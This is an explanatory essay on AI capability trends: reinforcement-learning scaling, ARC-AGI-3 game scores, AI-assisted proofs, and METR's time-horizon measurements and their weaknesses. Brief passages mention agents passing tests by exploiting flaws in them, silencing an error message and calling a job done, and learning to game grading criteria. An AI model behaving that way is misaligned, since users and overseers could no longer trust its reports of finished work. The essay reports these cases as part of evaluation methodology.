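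High enough revenue could loosen these limits, since electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI and TSMC could build factories much faster with more money. Otherwise, if scaling hasn't brought models to human level by about 2030, it will improve them much more slowly after that.

### The one-time rise of reinforcement learning

Some of the progress since 2024 may have come from an increase in computing power that can't be repeated. The first reasoning models used very little computing power for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so developers could multiply it cheaply. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which preceded it by only four months.

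In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculates how increasing reinforcement learning affects the total cost of training. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, doing ten times as much raises the total by only about 9%. If the two start at the same cost, doing ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times larger, and further increases raise it almost in proportion. Epoch AI made a similar argument in 2025 in *How far can reasoning models scale*, predicting that reinforcement learning would catch up with the overall training budget, perhaps within a year, and then grow only as fast as that budget, at about fourfold a year.

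Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning makes poor use of computing power. In OpenAI's graphs for a mathematics competition, letting the model use 100 times more computation per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase. Developers had already made one such increase by late 2025 while at most doubling their total training costs, but a second would multiply those costs by a million.

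Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord read his slopes from a few points on graphs whose axes had no numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope, and in one comparison a newer method of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as steeply as a standard one. Epoch AI accepts that long chains of reasoning are expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000, but it is still true that a small part of a budget can grow faster than the whole only for a while.

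Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted on these grounds that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Its premise has come true, as reinforcement learning now accounts for most training compute, according to 80,000 Hours. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for one model than was used to pretrain its base model.

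The slowdown hasn't happened so far. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was well above the trend in spring 2026, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached the top of a set of mathematics problems designed to stay out of reach. In November the evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks inside the company. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, when reinforcement learning was already growing rapidly.

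*Over eight months of progress in two* attributes much of the jump with Mythos to larger or better pretraining, though its figure for the amount of compute is a guess. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and tentatively credits about 80% of it to AI's help with the research. As recently as May, Todd still thought that AI's help was probably too small to speed up progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

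METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and a lower figure of 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The measure also favours tasks with clear answers, which suit reinforcement learning best. So the cheap growth in reinforcement learning was probably temporary, but it was a mistake to infer that overall progress would slow as soon as it ended. A slowdown in 2027 is still possible.

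### What scale can be expected to do

The claim that scale alone is enough has the least support, although it once looked strong. Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress in those years to doing more or less the same thing at a larger scale. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, but OpenAI retired it. Its scores were roughly on trend, so pretraining was still working, but reasoning models offered more for the money. Because developers turned to that cheaper option, nobody knows what another thousandfold increase in pretraining alone would have achieved.

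Scaling combined with incremental improvement has a much better record, at least for work that a computer can check. But that record includes reasoning models, which were a breakthrough. 80,000 Hours observes that a new source of progress has appeared every year or two and expects at least one more by 2030. Relying on this pattern means predicting that researchers will keep finding new methods, which is reasonable but differs from claiming that scaling and incremental improvement are enough. In a 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Many of them could still consistently expect AGI soon if they also expected new approaches.

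New methods can depend on scale. Before 2024, researchers had tried to make language models reason at length, but the models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a right answer, so reinforcement learning had little to reward. The method started to work once the underlying models were good enough. The same could be true of other missing abilities, in which case larger models would be necessary but not sufficient.

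The case for needing a new method is strongest for lasting learning. 80,000 Hours cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI can't learn most jobs without continual learning and far more efficient use of data, and that these will take a bigger breakthrough. But 80,000 Hours also says that more pretraining and longer context windows might get far enough. Which view is right depends partly on the target. Scale and incremental improvement might well produce an Automated Coder, because it works on tasks with plenty of automatic checks, in a codebase it can reread each time. They are much less likely to produce a system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, which include memory storage.

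## Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

In 2025 GPT-5 could deduce and plan well, but it scored zero on adapting to feedback in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. Nearly any definition of human-level AI requires that ability, because ordinary jobs regularly involve problems that no manual covers. Systems have improved greatly at it since then, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks probably accounts for most of the improvement.

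### How training produces longer reasoning

Language models could reason a little before anyone trained them to do it. In 2022, researchers found that a model answers hard questions better if it first writes out its steps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this began as an external harness around GPT-3, and OpenAI eventually developed that harness into o1. Unlike the earlier models, o1 practiced this kind of reasoning during training.

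Suppose a model attempts the same mathematics problem 16 times. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ, and four of them reach the right answer. An automatic check gives those four a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm compares each reward *r* with the average of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

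The average here is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a value of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the words of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, and moves on to other problems.

The model learns to write at length without being told to. Attempts in which it checks a sum, notices a contradiction or drops a hopeless approach succeed more often, so training reinforces those habits, which make its reasoning longer. Training rewards an attempt based only on its final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Over many problems, training still reinforces sound reasoning more, because it reaches the right answer more often.

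If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Besides lengthening its chain of thought, a model can use extra computation at answering time to try an answer, see what went wrong and revise it, or to make many attempts and choose one. The second method works very well if the answers can be checked. A model that solves a problem one time in five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If the answers can't be checked, the model might have to take a vote among them, which helps only if the right answer is the most common one.

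The gains were large on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The extra computation only halved the remaining errors, so most of the improvement came from using a reasoning model at all.

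The puzzles weren't entirely new to o3, though, because OpenAI had trained it on the public examples. Later models may have had even more practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation suspects that developers, perhaps by accident, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models hardly needed to adapt to new ones.

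### Games without instructions

The foundation created ARC-AGI-3 to make such preparation harder. It consists of 135 small games, which an in-house studio designed to differ from existing video games and from each other. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

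An AI gets almost no guidance beyond "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," so it must discover even what the keys do. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what can be learned from earlier ones.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI earns

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error, but only moves in the game count, so the model can reason between moves for as long as it likes. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. The official test also stops an AI after five times the human number of actions, so in practice a finished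 level earns at least about 4% and an unfinished one earns nothing.

The foundation set the baseline by testing 458 members of the public in San Francisco, each of whom had one attempt at any given game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, *h* was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best player on each level. This made luck too important, because in at least one game an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap for each level from 100% to 115%, so that a poor result on one level would no longer spoil an excellent run. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

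Even the new baseline is demanding. ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", which means at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, its figures add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%, and only two of 14 people finished the game called bp35. The median for a level also excludes everyone who never completed it. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so an AI that scores 100% is doing much better than the average person.

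### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tested soon afterwards, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of their play to find out why they scored so low.

Most often, the models noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In a game about painting, Opus 4.7 had learned within six moves how to turn a container and how to dip it in paint, but never worked out that it should combine the two to copy a target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. Sometimes a model won a level and drew the wrong lesson from it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game having wrongly concluded that clicking teleported its character, and it kept clicking on targets in the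 second level, which required it to push objects and match shapes.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory too early, whereas GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea and then failed to act on it. GPT-5.5 may have failed partly because it lost information from earlier moves. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Under those conditions, its newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced a sixth as much text.

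But models also improved a great deal without any change of harness. The table gives scores on the harder private games. Claude Opus 5's score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the latest results come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
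| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes as it played, in a compact algebra of its own that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. In a separate trial in which it could also run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze game, extended it to handle guards and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had rarely built and corrected a theory in this way.

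With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% on the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% on the highest. With OpenAI's harness, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, probably because it no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

Astra also learned from little experience. With OpenAI's harness and the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

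People were still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize says it paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they finished. (Its earlier account puts the base payment at about $130.) If people finished 42% of their attempts, as on the public games, each finished game cost about $35. On that assumption, Astra was roughly ten times as expensive, which would exceed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's limit of five times the cost of human labour. Epoch AI estimates that such costs are falling fast, so this may soon change.

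### Why the organisers don't call it AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games test only a small part of this ability. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal, whereas real work is often open-ended. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard in response to Astra's result.

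ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. This seems less convincing, since the human players didn't lose their private thoughts after every move. François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation, told critics that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer but not a harness built for the test, The Decoder reports. The foundation's early trials support that distinction, since a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

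Developers could also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games, as the foundation suspects happened with the older puzzles. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so this explanation for a near-perfect score is less likely, but still possible.

This progress doesn't seem to have needed a paradigm shift. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It ran on a single graphics processor for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The system didn't train on the test games. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs, which substitute for lasting memory within a game. Frieder credits many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own. Because Frieder designed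 the system for these tests, its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's, but it suggests that incremental improvement can produce large gains once reasoning models exist.

### Proofs that experts could not find

The same methods can go far beyond ordinary human ability in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI mentions in its account of the games. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns networks of points joined by edges. According to the conjecture, any network without a bridge (an edge whose removal would cut one part off from another) has a collection of loops that together use each edge exactly twice.

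A cube is an easy case. Each of its 12 edges borders two faces, so the outlines of the six faces use every edge twice. The same method works for any bridgeless network that you can draw on paper without crossing lines. Networks that can't be drawn that way are harder because they have no ready-made faces.

An even more famous result followed in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

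$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Bernhard Riemann extended this function to complex numbers and conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

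Most definitions of human-level AI don't require anything like this, since hardly anyone could do it. Even Hassabis's much stricter definition, which includes invention on Einstein's level, emphasises creating new theories more than proving other people's conjectures.

Proofs also suit current training unusually well. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a model can make thousands of failed attempts without misleading anyone. In Faisal's summary, the ARC Prize team said that AI had shown it could exhaustively work through open problems "once they are formalised". People had formalised both of these problems long before. No program can check in the same way whether a new question is worth asking. ARC Prize plans to use ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027, to test whether AI can invent new ideas.

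### Work without an automatic check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of whether it can automate AI research concentrate on work that is easy to check. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. A possible explanation, from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, is that reasoning models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether they are right.

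A failed trial shows that agents were bad at open-ended research, but you need results from at least two dates to show that a gap is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) comes closer to providing them. It compares estimates of AI's time horizon, which is how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. At 80% success, benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

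However, the benchmark figures in this comparison are extrapolations from a general index of capability. Real work also differs from benchmarks in several ways at once. An engineer's task may have unclear instructions or depend on an unfamiliar codebase, even if its result is easy to check. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence of a gap between benchmarks and real work than of a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks.

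Todd (2026) makes the opposite case in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, arguing that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Another test compares models' ratings of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety with experts' ratings. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated passages to ones by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time.

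Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, though he accepts that conceptual reasoning, creative writing and research taste may be improving more slowly than average. He thinks the gap is small because hard-to-check tasks can still be checked to some degree. For example, an experienced lawyer can grade a contract, though more slowly and less reliably than a program can grade code. Training can still use such grades, and skills learned on easily checked tasks partly carry over.

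Todd's examples are biased, because a task can't become a benchmark unless someone has found a way to grade it. A model that rates philosophical arguments well may also be unable to invent any, and a preference for a model's short passage doesn't show that it can write a good novel. Still, the improvement in legal work is hard to explain if current training helps only on tasks that can be checked exactly.

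Both sides could be partly right. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months on both checkable and open-ended tasks, but open-ended tasks are always two years behind. When AI can do 16-hour checkable tasks, it can do one-hour open-ended ones. A year later, the figures are 64 hours and four hours. The difference has grown from 15 hours to 60, but the delay is still two years, and AI needs no new method to reach 64 hours on open-ended tasks.

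A constant delay would only postpone human-level AI, but a growing one might mean that open-ended work needs another breakthrough. How much that matters depends on the definition of human-level AI. An Automated Coder could leave most open-ended decisions to the project's researchers. Under the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition, a system can fail on a tenth of each job's tasks, which might cover the open-ended part of a bookkeeper's job but not of a scientist's or a manager's.

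## Carrying out long tasks without supervision

Most jobs require people to work towards a goal for hours or days without anyone checking each step. A programmer who moves a company's records to a new database has to plan the order of the work, notice if some records go missing, find out why, and recover them. She also has to keep the goal in mind, so that she doesn't, say, silence an error message and call the job done. AI researchers often call this ability agency. Any definition of human-level AI based on doing jobs requires it, and so does the definition of an Automated Coder.

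METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that AI agents in early 2025 couldn't reliably do even low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. They often had the skills and knowledge for each step but struggled to carry out many steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, has a 37% chance of finishing a task of 100 steps. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance rises to 90%. Without repairs, it would need 99.9% accuracy on every step to do as well.

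### How METR calculates a time horizon

In the paper behind that announcement, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, meaning the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

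An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the test. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The formula in METR (2026) is equivalent to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The fit chooses *h* and β for each agent to match its results as closely as possible, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

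$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 but 15 minutes when β is 0.5. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in the length of task they can complete reliably.

A time horizon measures difficulty. The AI itself may finish much sooner, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means roughly even odds across two-hour tasks as a group, but the odds vary widely from task to task. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task,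 because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

### From minutes to many hours

In January 2026 METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, called version 1.1. The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, except the last, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

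| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
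| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

Growth looks faster in recent years, and faster still with the new tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. Some of the difference in the second row comes from the tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

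METR warned in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Version 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. If a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, there is little evidence of where its limit lies. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Opus 4.6's 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes provides almost no extra information, and calls for tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days.

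A handful of tasks can also change the result. Removing the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few tasks in AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them.

The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Using a separate set of machine-learning tasks, *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's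 figure, but a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's rate since 2023.

Equal doublings may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, while difficulty rises steadily at other lengths. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 may have come from passing through this easier range.

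On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader set of measurements that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities kept growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation is also a long task, so recent models can have a long time horizon in programming and still be unable to complete a research project.

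### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 Ord discussed a simple model of why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional *h*, just as half of a radioactive substance decays in each half-life:

$$p(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

The 80% horizon is the time at which this equals 0.8, which works out as about 0.32*h*. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model gives these chances:

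| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 5 hours 9 minutes | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 18% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 0.1% |

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported at the time that METR's estimate was 25 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, the model predicts an 80% horizon of more than five hours, and if it was longer, the gap is wider.

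So agents fail on fairly short tasks more often than their record on long tasks would suggest. One possible reason is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, for instance because agents are most likely to go wrong when first trying to understand the problem. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5's results support the second explanation, since an agent that only made random slips wouldn't fail every attempt at some tasks and pass every attempt at others. More care wouldn't help much with tasks that an agent always fails, because it probably lacks a specific skill or piece of knowledge they require.

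Part of the gap may also come from the curve METR fits. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there flatten the whole curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as passed by Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. METR also tried a curve that treats failure like death in a survival study and lets the risk rise or fall with task length. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve did, so the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

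### Why a long horizon is not a job

Like new hires or freelancers, METR's human testers have never seen the project before. An employee who knows the codebase, the customers and recent decisions would often finish the same task much sooner. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in an eight-hour day.

The tasks also cover only a small part of the economy. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. An agent that can program for a day might manage only minutes of some other job. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with complete instructions, a definite measure of success and no colleagues to consult. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

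Automatic tests check whether a program works, but they can miss other weaknesses in an agent's code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. METR also graded one attempt per task by hand, judging whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. Graders looked for missing functions, too few tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and other quality problems. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the project couldn't easily use as it was.

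A larger study used SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software problems with automatic tests. METR (2026) sent solutions that had passed the tests to people who maintain such projects, after removing stray debugging files so that these wouldn't count against the agents. Four experienced developers reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected about half of the ones that passed, The Decoder reports. Many of the rejected solutions hadn't fixed the underlying problem, so the tests had missed substantive failures as well as poor style. But people also often revise their code after a review, and a rejected first attempt doesn't show that an agent couldn't have responded to the criticism.

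Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built the FrontierCode benchmark around the maintainers' standard. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and defined what they would accept into their own projects. They spent over 40 hours creating each task, which is not an estimate of how long a person would need to solve it. The grading combines automatic tests with detailed lists of criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 averages five attempts and gives a solution zero if it fails any criterion the maintainers consider essential.

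Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The following month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores on it, the highest of which was Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1%. If the scoring still works as in version 1.1, this is an average of points, so maintainers wouldn't necessarily accept 49% of the model's solutions. The score still suggests that models whose METR horizons were already too long to measure well had difficulty writing code good enough to keep.

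Data from real work support the same conclusion. The figures Naam gives for September 2026 imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal research work and nine minutes on Google's. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, that success rate would mean an 80% horizon of around 50 minutes. OpenAI's agents must therefore have failed at many short tasks as well, perhaps because of unclear requests or missing access, and greater endurance wouldn't fix those failures.

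### Longer training tasks and better harnesses

Reinforcement learning works only if some attempts succeed, so developers must lengthen the training tasks gradually. If a model has a 16-hour horizon and a constant hourly risk of failure, more than 90% of groups of 16 attempts at a week-long task would include at least one success, but fewer than 2% would for a month-long task. Lengthening the tasks this way is incremental improvement, and the steady growth in horizons suggests that it works.

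But long attempts take a lot of compute, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of several thousand actions led to success. Rewarding intermediate stages helps if a program can check them. Training also needs to reward the qualities that maintainers look for, or agents will get better at producing long work that passes tests and still needs rewriting. FrontierCode's criteria are one way of grading those qualities, though a model could learn to game them.

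Harnesses help most when they remove a particular handicap. Keeping the model's private reasoning between moves greatly improved performance on ARC-AGI-3, but METR's change of testing software for version 1.1 made little difference. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, the coding products that many engineers use. METR now lists both on its website among the harnesses it chooses from.

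A harness can also add supervision by having a second model check each stage. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon splits a 16-hour task into four equal parts. Under the constant-risk model, it has an 84% chance of completing each part. If the checker catches every failure and the agent retries until it succeeds, it always finishes the task, with about 19% more work. If the checker misses half of the failures, the overall chance of success is 70%, compared with 50% without checking. The benefit therefore depends on the quality of the checking, which is likely to be worst on work without clear measures of success. Some tasks are also hard to divide in advance, because the agent discovers what the later parts are only by doing the earlier ones.

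### How reliable human-level work has to be

People fail at long tasks too. METR calculates task lengths from successful human attempts only, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raised AI horizons by 28% to 47%. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing AI with people's actual success rate at each length. A discussion there concludes that, by the time of Claude 4.5, AI's success rate declined about as slowly as METR's human testers' did as tasks got longer. If that holds, requiring an 80% or 99% success rate on every task would be stricter than requiring human-level performance. But the testers were new to each task, so matching them is easier than matching the professionals in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition.

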